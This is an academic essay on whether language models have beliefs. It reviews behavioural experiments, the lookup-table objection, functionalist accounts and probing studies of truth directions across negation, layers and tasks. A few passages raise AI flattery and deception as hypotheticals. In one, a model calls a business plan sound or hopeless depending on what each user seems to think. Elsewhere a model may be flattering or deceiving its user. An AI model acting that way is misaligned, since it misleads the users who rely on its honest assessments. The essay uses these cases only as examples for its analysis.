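Dennett's test is empirical, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned a limited version of it into an experiment. They asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a language model's degree of belief in a claim, could account for the model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

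They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judges whether a given player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions had the higher average outcome.

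Each model answered 16 prompts per case. In three of them, it rated how likely the claim was, using a number, a verbal scale or a choice among ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the other 12 expressed four decision rules in three ways each. For example, the same rule could be expressed as an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least 10%, an instruction to treat a missed case as 9 times as bad as a needless screening, or a bet that wins 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. These are the same problem for someone who maximizes expected value. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet's expected value is 9*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 10%.

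Smolin and Wilder call the degree of belief *z* and assume that the chance of a "yes" to decision *j* follows the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and α and β are constants for that decision. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. The restriction matters, since without some such limit a single number could encode any behaviour whatever. With invented values of α = 2.2 and β = 2, a model would recommend screening 10% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.25, and 90% of the time when *z* is 0.5. Its decision threshold would be 0.25. To set the scale, the formula for the numerical report makes its average equal to *z*.

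In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, was between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers for *z*, or a more flexible formula, did not detectably improve the predictions.

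A harder test comes closest to a behavioural counterpart of uniformity. Smolin and Wilder fitted one formula, with shared constants, to decisions in two domains and applied it to the third. They still needed some of the model's answers about each new case to infer *z*, but they did not adjust the formula to the new domain. For the strongest models, AUROC stayed close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. The same rule linked degree of belief to decision for both kidney patients and werewolves. We cannot infer from this whether the models' activations also have a common format.

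The results also bear on Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for looking inside models, which is that behaviour provides too little evidence. A model can't collect winnings, but it can recommend a bet at stated odds, and the strongest models did so at probabilities close to the thresholds that the odds imply. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet. For the best models, a single stated numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers together.

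Smolin and Wilder conclude that highly capable models behave coherently enough that we can predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them, while early models are "not necessarily productively viewed as having beliefs". They qualify the claim about early models because even these weaker models' answers varied systematically with *z*, and they suggest that these models may have degrees of belief that don't work quite like probabilities. They take no position on whether belief needs a particular inner state.

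A short program could pass the test perfectly on the kidney cases by computing a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and comparing it with the stated threshold. Wilder agrees, in a separate essay, that predictability isn't enough and that the prediction has to be based on what a rational agent would believe and do. The program meets that standard too, within its small domain. But it wouldn't work on the werewolf cases, so the breadth of the results matters more than their accuracy in any one domain. However, all three domains involve a yes-or-no question and a single decision, and a person's beliefs help to explain a far wider range of things.

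### Imitation and telling users what they want to hear

A common worry is that a model trained on human writing may reproduce what believers write without believing any of it. For a superficialist, belief consists in a pattern of behaviour, so the model has beliefs if its imitation remains stable and extends to new questions, inferences and decisions, but not if it covers only familiar phrases.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the attributes that models named as most important in simple choices with the attributes that most influenced those choices. In one theme, a model had to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then name the attribute that mattered most. From 400 such problems per theme, they estimated how much weight each attribute carried in the model's choices,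 then used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. Across three themes and four model families, the predictions were right 80.4% of the time, but the attribute the model named was the one with the most estimated influence only about 61% of the time. When they replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the label, the models almost never named the irrelevant attribute.

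The choices were therefore too systematic to be noise, although the models' accounts of them were less reliable. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, because the weights are themselves estimates of what drove the choices. The experiment also measures something closer to a set of priorities than to a belief that something is the case. Still, a dispositionalist should treat the result as a mixed case, in which part of the expected pattern is present but the verbal part is weak.

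Flattery is a harder case. Suppose a model tells one user that a business plan is sound and another that it is hopeless, depending on what each seems to think. On Schwitzgebel's conditions, the model has no stable belief\* about the plan, unless the users' opinions count as evidence. An interpretationist could instead say that the model believes the plan is hopeless and wants to please. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour when nobody's feelings are at stake, for instance when the model has to invest a fixed budget. Smolin and Wilder's prompts contain no user's opinion, so their results don't show how models behave when there is one to agree with. If a model adapted to its audience in every situation anyone could set up, behaviour would not distinguish the hypotheses, but a probe might.

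Because one model can imitate characters who disagree, Wilder also asks whether a belief belongs to the model itself, the model with a certain prompt, or the model in a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning came before. A model's belief about a case thus depends partly on the conversation, so a researcher who compares behaviour with activations should take both from the same conversation.

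### The lookup table

Ned Block devised the best-known argument against purely behavioural accounts of the mind. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to an hour long. Whatever its partner types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, yet it does no reasoning, and most people are reluctant to credit it with thoughts of its own. If they are right, there is more to belief than behaviour.

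Nobody could build such a machine. If each word in a 100-word conversation had only ten sensible continuations, the table would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A language model with eight billion weights can't store such a table, so it must produce most of its answers in some other way. But the size of the table doesn't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

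One reply is to accept the conclusion. Schwitzgebel explains that on behaviourist and interpretationist views, even a figure of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it would always act and react just as a believer does. On his own, less permissive view, a table without experiences would be an in-between case at best, because it would lack the phenomenal dispositions.

Dennett could answer differently, although he doesn't discuss the table in *True Believers*. He argues there that his apparently shallow criterion places a "severe constraint" on what a believer can be like inside. A thermostat has only a few belief-like states, and they could just as well be about the water in a tank, since one could connect the same device to a tank instead of a boiler. As it gains eyes, information about geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, its insides must become far more complex, and fewer other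 jobs would suit it. In practice, anything that copes with an open-ended world needs rich inner connections. This explains why real believers aren't tables, but a defender of Block can say that it concedes the point, because the inner connections now seem to be what makes something a believer.

If the lookup-table objection succeeds, belief requires the right kind of inner processing as well as behaviour. A theory could require both, as Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein's does. Uniformity is a much more specific requirement, because a system could compute its answers about cities and numbers in two different formats, converting between them when necessary, and still be nothing like a lookup table.

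### Beliefs as causes of dispositions

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel has the order of explanation backwards. They conclude that a belief is stored information, which helps to cause a person's dispositions and does not consist in them. What people do depends on how a belief combines with their desires and other beliefs. Someone who thinks a cup contains hemlock will normally not drink from it, but Socrates knew what was in his cup and drank. On learning that it is 6.30 a.m., one person gets up to catch a train and another goes back to sleep. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any typical effects, except that people who hold it will say so if they want to be informative.

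The Napoleon example applies directly to language models, because most of the statements researchers use to test probes are of the same kind. The main disposition that goes with believing such a statement is to give the right answer. That disposition depends on an aim to inform, which is in doubt whenever a model may be flattering or deceiving its user.

Schwitzgebel allows for exceptions such as Socrates, so long as something explains them. He also argues that we can say people act "because" of their beliefs without committing ourselves to inner causes, since a glass can break because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. Interpretationists have a stronger reply, because they never assign a belief its own list of effects. Smolin and Wilder's formula for new domains likewise combines the degree of belief with the decision threshold, so the same belief leads to different choices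 at different odds.

The remaining complaint is that behavioural accounts explain too little. Moore and Botterill imagine that you can no longer recall an old friend's name, Konstantin, but would pick it out from a list. A dispositionalist can say that you partly fit the pattern for believing that this is his name. Moore and Botterill say that the information is still there but you have trouble reaching it, which also explains why a hint helps. Claude's muddled answer about manganese raises the same issue. The model listed the right elements in the right order and still began with the wrong one, so it may have had the information and failed to use it at first. A researcher would have to look at its activations to find out, and the case for inner causes seems strong on this point.

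Placing belief in behaviour does not yet give a reason to require uniformity. Moore and Botterill think beliefs come in many formats, including map-like knowledge of a city, images of familiar faces and memories of what lavender smells like. Uniformity allows this variation in content. But if maps, images and sentences can all guide action as beliefs do, anyone who wants a common mark of acceptance across them has to explain why it is needed.

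## Accounts that need inner representations but not a common one

On a middle position, belief requires inner representations, but they need not all take the same form. On this view, a model believes that Paris is in France if it has an internal state with that content and the state helps produce its output in the way beliefs do. The state behind its belief that 2 + 3 = 5 has to meet the same conditions, but the model may encode acceptance differently in the two cases. A model whose activations mark truth along one direction for cities and another for sums could therefore have beliefs about both.

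If a state played this role but researchers could not easily interpret or measure it, Herrmann and Levinstein would not count it as a belief. A defender of the middle position would, since researchers' difficulty in measuring the state would not make it any less of a belief.

Writers who keep uniformity as a requirement do not always mean the same thing by it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, restate it as the condition that beliefs occur across domains. This leaves open whether one decoding method must work in every domain. Someone who identifies a representation by its role could say that the same representation occurs in two domains even if the model encodes it differently in each.

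### Harding's conditions on representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has asked when a probe has found a genuine representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Herrmann and Levinstein summarize her three conditions:

- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses the pattern in the right way to perform its task.
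- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, get the property wrong.

Suppose a model reads "I ate these" and a probe finds a pattern that marks "these" as plural. The pattern carries information about number if it differs reliably between singular and plural words. To test whether the model uses the pattern, a researcher can change it from plural to singular and see whether "apple" becomes a more likely next word than "apples". The pattern can also be wrong. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might mark the subject as singular because "cabinet" is the nearest noun, and continue with "is".

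The same tests apply to truth, one domain at a time. A direction for city statements carries information if it separates true ones from false ones, and it misrepresents if "Sydney is the capital of Australia" gets a high score. A different direction could meet the same conditions for sums. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate their criterion of use with two invented prompts, in which a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain and buying the cheaper of two record players. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should recommend a newspaper instead. If they do the same to "75 is bigger than 50", it should recommend the more expensive record player. Both interventions could succeed even if they required different directions.

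Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion to their accuracy criterion, and her use criterion to their own. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that represents truth can assign a claim the wrong truth value. They also say that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties. Uniformity therefore doesn't follow from Harding's account of representation, but is added to it.

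A pattern that works only for cities may still represent truth, and not just "true statement about a city", because a limited range does not by itself change what something represents. A clinical thermometer that works only between 35 and 42 degrees still represents temperature, and it can do so by a different mechanism from an oven thermometer. The comparison is imperfect, since one can check two thermometers against each other where their ranges overlap. For truth, the corresponding check would use statements that involve both cities and arithmetic, such as "Paris has more than 2 + 3 inhabitants".

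### Goldstein and Levinstein on whether ChatGPT has a mind

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use a much broader set of conditions. They ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, starting with whether models represent the world at all. They draw five conditions from existing theories of mental representation and argue that models satisfy each of them.

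Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is evidence for the first condition, that internal states carry information about the world.

The next condition is that those states help to cause the system's behaviour. A powerful probe might recover only the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from the rules. Researchers therefore edited the activations for particular squares, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to show that the probes had found the model's own representation. They do not ask whether it encodes "black" the same way across squares.

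Structural theories add a further condition, that relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they represent. For example, after seeing how a few shades of red match numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could work out codes for shades of blue. Other theories require that a selection process, such as evolution, gave a state its function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does this for a language model, since it keeps the weights that reduce errors. Neither condition requires a common mark of truth, because structure concerns how the contents are related, and selection could favour different encodings for different subjects.

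Their remaining condition comes closer to uniformity. Following Jerry Fodor, they consider whether representations must affect behaviour as ordinary reasoning would lead us to expect. They look for evidence in world models, which are internal representations of what exists and how it works, and which they say require "coherent and consistent representations across contexts". One study they cite found that Llama-2 models represent location in the same way for cities and landmarks. This shows that the models are consistent in how they represent where something is, but not that they have a common way of marking claims as true.

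Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss contrary results. Some researchers think Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein say this may make its behaviour less psychological, but suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but extremely complex and sensitive to context. Since they also think a system can meet their conditions to varying degrees, relying on many narrow rules would weaken the case for a mind without ruling one out.

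In a footnote, they ask whether belief also requires a model to systematically tag sentences as true or false and use the tag to decide what to output. They say they have no full answer. If belief does require this, their account would come closer to requiring uniformity, though a model could still use one tag for geography and another for arithmetic.

### Stable action and uniform encoding

Goldstein and Levinstein think a believer must represent the world and also have robust dispositions to act, with beliefs and desires working together to produce its actions. They find some support for this in models that act as software-writing agents, but users set these agents' goals, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They think this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

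They offer two replies that others could develop. One is that each conversation may create a separate agent. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may stay fixed while the model's statements vary. They conclude that the evidence on action is not yet decisive.

Stability across prompts is different from uniformity across domains. A model could encode truth differently for statements about cities and statements about sums, yet use both encodings however the prompt is worded. It could also have a single truth direction for all subjects but not use it when asked to play a character. So a theory that requires inner representations to guide action stably need not require a common code, and finding a common code would not show that the guidance is stable.

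Levinstein co-wrote both papers, which are compatible because they address different questions. With Herrmann, he asks which representations researchers could measure and usefully treat as beliefs. With Goldstein, he asks whether models satisfy existing theories of the mind. The papers' lists of conditions overlap a good deal, since accuracy resembles carrying information, use resembles causing behaviour, and coherence is part of reasoning in familiar ways. Structure and selection appear only in the paper with Goldstein, and uniformity only in the one with Herrmann. We would expect this if uniformity is a requirement for measuring belief and not part of what belief is.

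### Truth as the standard of belief

A state that represents the world and guides output could still be a supposition or something imagined. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes belief from these by its standard of correctness. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining the same falsehood just because it is false.

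This raises a problem for models that have learned only to predict text. Their internal states work as they should if they help predict the next token. A simple but false picture of the world might do that better than a true one, and it would not be defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. But developers usually train a model further, and may reward it for being truthful. States that training selects for truthfulness can acquire truth as their standard, and so become beliefs.

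On this account, whether a state is a belief depends on the purpose training has given it, so its format can vary. Training could select one state for being right about medicine and a differently encoded one for being right about law. If training rewarded truthfulness in medicine but only persuasiveness in advertising, the model might have beliefs about medicine but not about advertising, even if it used the same code for both.

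Hofweber and colleagues propose a single way of measuring strength of belief for every subject, based on the probabilities that a model gives to the next token. This method works at the model's output, where different internal encodings may already have led to the same word. It therefore does not commit Hofweber and colleagues to a common encoding inside the model.

### Belief defined by its role

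The general argument for allowing different encodings is multiple realization, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1960s. An octopus and a human can presumably both feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different, so pain cannot be one particular kind of human brain state. Functionalists concluded that pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and leads to distress and avoidance. They treat belief similarly. The belief that it is raining is a state that evidence of rain tends to produce and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella.

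If a state is a belief because of the role it plays, and physically different states can play that role, then two states can be encoded differently and both be beliefs. The usual examples compare different creatures, but uniformity concerns a single model, so the argument also needs the claim that one system can fill the same role in several ways. Ordinary software often does this. A payroll program may record full-time status as 1 or 0 in one file and as Y or N in another. Both entries do the same job as long as every part of the program that reads them uses the right convention.

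On Fodor's theory, a very strong form of representationalism, thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that stores a sentence in machine language meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O, and retrieves it when someone asks what water is made of. The robot could also store such a sentence as a hope or a guess, so something else has to make it a belief. Fodor pictured a believer as having the sentence in a "belief box", and someone who wants it to be true as having it in a "desire box". The boxes stand for roles rather than places in the head. A sentence in the belief box plays the role of a belief, which includes serving as a premise in reasoning and guiding action. The sentences in the box need not share any other feature.

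Fodor wanted a common format for the content of beliefs. All the sentences in the belief box are in the same language, which he thought the whole species shares. Uniformity instead requires a common mark of acceptance, whatever the format of the content.

Role also matters because even a perfectly uniform code might mark an attitude other than belief. Friedman and Duede raise the possibility that models accept claims without believing them, in Michael Bratman's sense of treating a claim as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings. Both attitudes can occur in every domain, fit together logically and affect what a system does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish them, and recommend changing the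 stakes and the evidence separately to see which affects the model's behavior.

They make a similar point about fragmented belief, the view that a person has different beliefs available in different contexts. Someone may be able to type the code for their front door but not recite it over the phone, so a test that relied only on speech would miss that they have this information.

None of this counts against a model that has a common code. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies all four criteria, including uniformity, and describes its results as fitting minimal functionalism. But a functionalist has no reason to demand a common code unless the role of belief requires one.

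### Combining claims from different subjects

The best argument that belief requires a common representation is that a person can use any two beliefs as premises in the same inference, whatever they are about. A reasoning step that handles "and" must therefore be able to combine a judgment about cities with one about arithmetic.

The invented two-number activations from the beginning show the difficulty. After subtracting the average, "Paris is in France" is (2, 1) and the false "2 + 3 = 6" is (1, −2). Suppose a later step handles "and" by accepting the combined statement if both parts score above zero. If it reads only the first number, the scores are 2 and 1, and it wrongly accepts "Paris is in France and 2 + 3 = 6". If it reads only the second number, it rejects that statement but wrongly accepts "Paris is in Japan and 2 + 3 = 5", because "Paris is in Japan" is (−2, 1) and "2 + 3 = 5"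 is (1, 2). Adding the two numbers, which gives the score along the shared direction (1, 1), gets both cases right, because each true statement then scores 3 and each false one −1.

The model could manage without a shared direction if it kept track of subjects and applied one rule to a pair of city claims, another to a pair of sums and a third to a mixed pair. With ten formats, it would need 55 such rules for "and" alone. Converting each format into a common one would take only ten conversions and one rule. A shared form is therefore simpler, but a model need not use one, because large models have room for many special rules, as the rival account of Othello-GPT suggests. A model might also learn rules for the pairs that often occur in its training text and do badly on the others. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model makes more mistakes when a statement joins two subjects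 that people rarely mention together.

Reasoning across subjects does not always require a mark of truth either. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country where Kyoto is. It can retrieve "Japan" and then use "Japan" to retrieve "yen". It never has to judge whether "Kyoto is in Japan" is true, because nothing has suggested otherwise. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research that traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which could answer questions by combining separately stored facts. The intermediate result has to be in a form that the next step can use, but that is a requirement on content and does not call for a mark of truth. In Fodor's terms, the model draws on a fact already in its belief box.

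A mark of truth becomes useful when the model has to assess a claim it might reject, as when a user says Kyoto is in China or two documents disagree. The argument from reasoning is strongest here, because the model may have to combine its verdicts on claims about unrelated subjects. Probe experiments usually put a model in this kind of situation by mixing true and false statements.

### A shared form at the point of combination

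Even then, the verdicts need a common format only where the model combines them. To take an invented example, a model could assess a claim about a city in one format at layer 8 and a sum in another at layer 14, then convert both to a common format by layer 18, where it works out what follows from them. The research on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a comparable arrangement for languages. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the same core features are active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate circuits for each language handle only the final translation. This finding again concerns content, but it shows that a model can have a common format in the middle of its processing without having one throughout.

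Even Herrmann and Levinstein's extreme case requires a common code at only one layer. If the invented model always converted its verdicts to a common code by layer 18, even when judging a single statement, a probe at that layer could read them all in the same way. The model would then satisfy uniformity, even though a probe at layer 8 would work for cities and fail for sums. The middle position and the uniformity requirement would therefore lead to the same conclusion about this model.

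They could give different answers if the model converted a verdict only when combining it with something else. A probe that read one statement at a time would then find no common mark at any layer. A researcher might still find one by adding "and 2 + 2 = 4" to every statement, which leaves its truth value unchanged, and reading the activations where the model assesses the combination. If this worked for every subject, it would be a single rule of the kind that Herrmann and Levinstein say could preserve uniformity as techniques improve. However, the added words might prompt a judgement the model would not otherwise have made.

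A model might never put its verdicts into a shared form and instead have a separate rule for every pair of subjects. If those rules worked well enough, its states could still play the role of beliefs, and a functionalist would have no good reason to deny that they were beliefs. This would be the piecemeal truth-tracking that Herrmann and Levinstein concede. A probe for cities should fail on sums at every layer of such a model, but only at the earlier layers of a model that converts its verdicts to a shared form late.

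## What happens when a probe trained on one domain is tried on another

Transfer tests can help show whether a model converts its judgments on different subjects to a shared form. The results so far depend on the layer, the model, the prompt, and whether the model has just read or written a statement.

### Two directions for affirmative and negated statements

Negated sentences produced the first clear failure, since probes trained on affirmative statements did worse than chance on them. In *Truth is Universal*, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained this with a formula for a statement's activation:

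h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation of the set the statement comes from, such as negated statements about cities. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every topic. Truth therefore shifts the activation by t_G + t_P in affirmative statements and by t_G − t_P in negated ones.

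The truth direction is therefore t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. Their dot product is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so its sign depends only on which vector is longer. The table shows two invented cases. In case 1, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), so the affirmative direction is (1, 2) and the negated one is (1, −2). In case 2, t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), so the directions are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The table's scores come from a probe trained on affirmative statements.

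| Statement | Case 1: h − μ | Case 1: score | Case 2: h − μ | Case 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

In case 1, the cosine between the two truth directions is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, and the probe ranks every false negated statement above every true one. In case 2, the cosine is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and the probe ranks them all correctly. A probe that used only t_G would rank all the statements correctly in both cases.

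The t_P term marks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The product τ·p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". If t_P is the longer vector, a probe trained on affirmative statements mostly detects matching pairs.

Bürger and his co-authors estimated the vectors t_G and t_P at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using statements about cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animals, inventors and scientific facts, together with their negations. They left out one topic at a time and tested the vectors on it. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A direction learned from affirmative and negated statements also worked on sentences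 with "and" or "or". A classifier based on t_G did nearly as well in German as in English.

These results are good evidence of transfer between topics, and the wording of the sentences doesn't seem to explain it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a check on similar experiments by Marks and Tegmark. The check used a classifier that was given only short sequences of words from each statement and none of the model's activations. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish words, which is chance. The published probes for two Llama-2 models were right 96% and 99% of the time.

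The model also had narrower features, which coincided with truth in only one subject. When Bürger and his co-authors removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics.

Affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different cut-offs between "true" and "false", which AUROC does not show. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* therefore estimates from the activations whether a statement contains a negation and takes this into account. This still seems to be a single decoding method in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, because the same rule applies to every statement and nobody has to specify in advance whether it is negated.

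### How the two directions change with depth

Bürger and his co-authors used the model's activations at one layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used nine tasks, six about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic.

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
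|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Recall two facts and apply "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
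| F5 | Count for two countries over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece (six cities follow) |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on simple facts (F0) was almost perfect on other simple facts. On negated facts (F1), the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but then classified them well in the middle layers.

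The two vectors explain why. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and his co-authors had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. If the vectors are roughly at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths and can be used to estimate the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions. At layer 7 the cosine is (10 − 38)/(10 + 38), or about −0.6, as in case 1 of the invented example. At layer 12 it is about 0, and in later layers it is positive, as in case 2.

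Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. On this reading, the early layers detect that Paris and Australia don't belong together, and only later does the model combine this with "not" to determine whether the whole sentence is true. At layer 12 the model is partway through this process, so both signals are strong. The formula may still describe the activations at every layer if the lengths of t_G and t_P can change. But the new results undermine the idea that a model's final representation of truth needs both directions. They also suggest that a probe for simple facts at layer 7 doesn't measure truth at all, even though it makes almost no mistakes on the statements it was trained for.

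Models can complete this stage at different depths. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on simple statements about geography and tested them on negated ones in two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. He read both models' activations about two-thirds of the way through their layers, at the end of a prompt that asked for a judgement. In the base models, trained only to predict text, the probes were still inverted, with AUROCs equivalent to about 0.18 and 0.16. After further training on example dialogues, the figures were about 0.69 and 0.98.

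The base models did encode whether negated statements were true, since probes trained on those statements separated true from false perfectly at the same depth. But they encoded it along a different direction from the one learned by the probe for simple statements. So the later layers of a model don't always encode truth along the same direction for affirmative and negated statements, and further training can change whether they do.

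### Differences between models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that transfer across negation depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated ones about the same topic, for six topics and eight Llama models. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
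|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

On this basis, Bao and colleagues questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the earlier failure came from the probing technique. They tried four kinds of probe, including a small neural network, and the choice made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat onward. They attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models themselves, and think a simple probe is enough when a model has a consistent truth direction.

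The trend is clear, but the test was easy to pass. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success, although it ranks 45% of the true-false pairs the wrong way round. Bao and colleagues also read each model at a single layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 12 or 13. Poulis and colleagues found the two vectors equally strong at about that depth, so we would expect a probe there to succeed on only some of the topics. Bao and colleagues' results can't show whether the weaker models lack a consistent direction or only form one at a later layer.

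Probes on the 8B model did better with statements that combine two facts. Bao and colleagues trained probes on all the simple affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on statements that joined the same facts with "and" or "or". Every probe succeeded on every topic, though scores were lower for "or" than for "and" on three of the six. This doesn't conflict with the mixed results on negation, because these probes were trained on negated statements too.

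### From facts to arithmetic and counting

Even when probes are trained and tested on the same kind of task, the layers at which they work also vary by task. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes for simple, negated and combined facts became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic worked only in much later layers, probably because the model has to compute an answer before it can compare it with the one in the statement.

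Transfer between the two subjects can still be very good. At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained only on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simpler city tasks, F0 to F2. At least one direction therefore works for both subjects, unlike in the invented model from the beginning of the discussion, where a direction for sums was useless for cities. This does not guarantee that a probe trained on cities will work on sums, because a probe's success depends on how the activations vary in the domain where it is tested.

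Probes transferred poorly when the tasks were harder. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to the city tasks, and on sums with three operations its AUROC was below 0.65. Probes for simple facts also did badly on statements that required counting cities. Training on a harder task did not fix this. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 when the list contained five, although a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82.

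The model may not be counting when a list has only two cities. It can check "Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille" by checking whether both are in France. Truth became readable in this task at about the same depth as for statements with "and", which fits that explanation. To find out where the difficulty starts, Poulis and colleagues tried lists of three and four cities. Most of the drop, from an AUROC of about 1 to about 0.8, came with three cities, when the shortcut no longer worked.

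Subject matter is a poor guide to where transfer will fail. Transfer worked from sums to cities but failed between two tasks about the locations of cities, even though both tasks drew on the same facts. If uniformity requires consistency across domains, those domains have to include different kinds of task within one subject.

The harder statements were also longer, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. Poulis and colleagues also didn't test whether the models could solve the tasks when answering in their own words. Transfer to the harder counting tasks was poor in all four models they studied, which had between 2 and 9 billion weights. Larger models, which can do such calculations more reliably, might show better transfer.

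### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement without any instruction. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three simpler city tasks, the truth directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles. That angle comes from ordinary cosine similarity, which can be misleading, but at some layers a probe trained on plain statements also did much worse on the same kind of statement when the model was asked to judge it.

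The instruction to make a judgement also improved transfer. Across the prompts that included it, the probe for sums with one operation reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the simpler city tasks, up from 0.96. The probe for sums with two operations, which had transferred only weakly without an instruction, reached 0.96. Different wordings of the instruction produced very similar directions. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not produce the same improvement.

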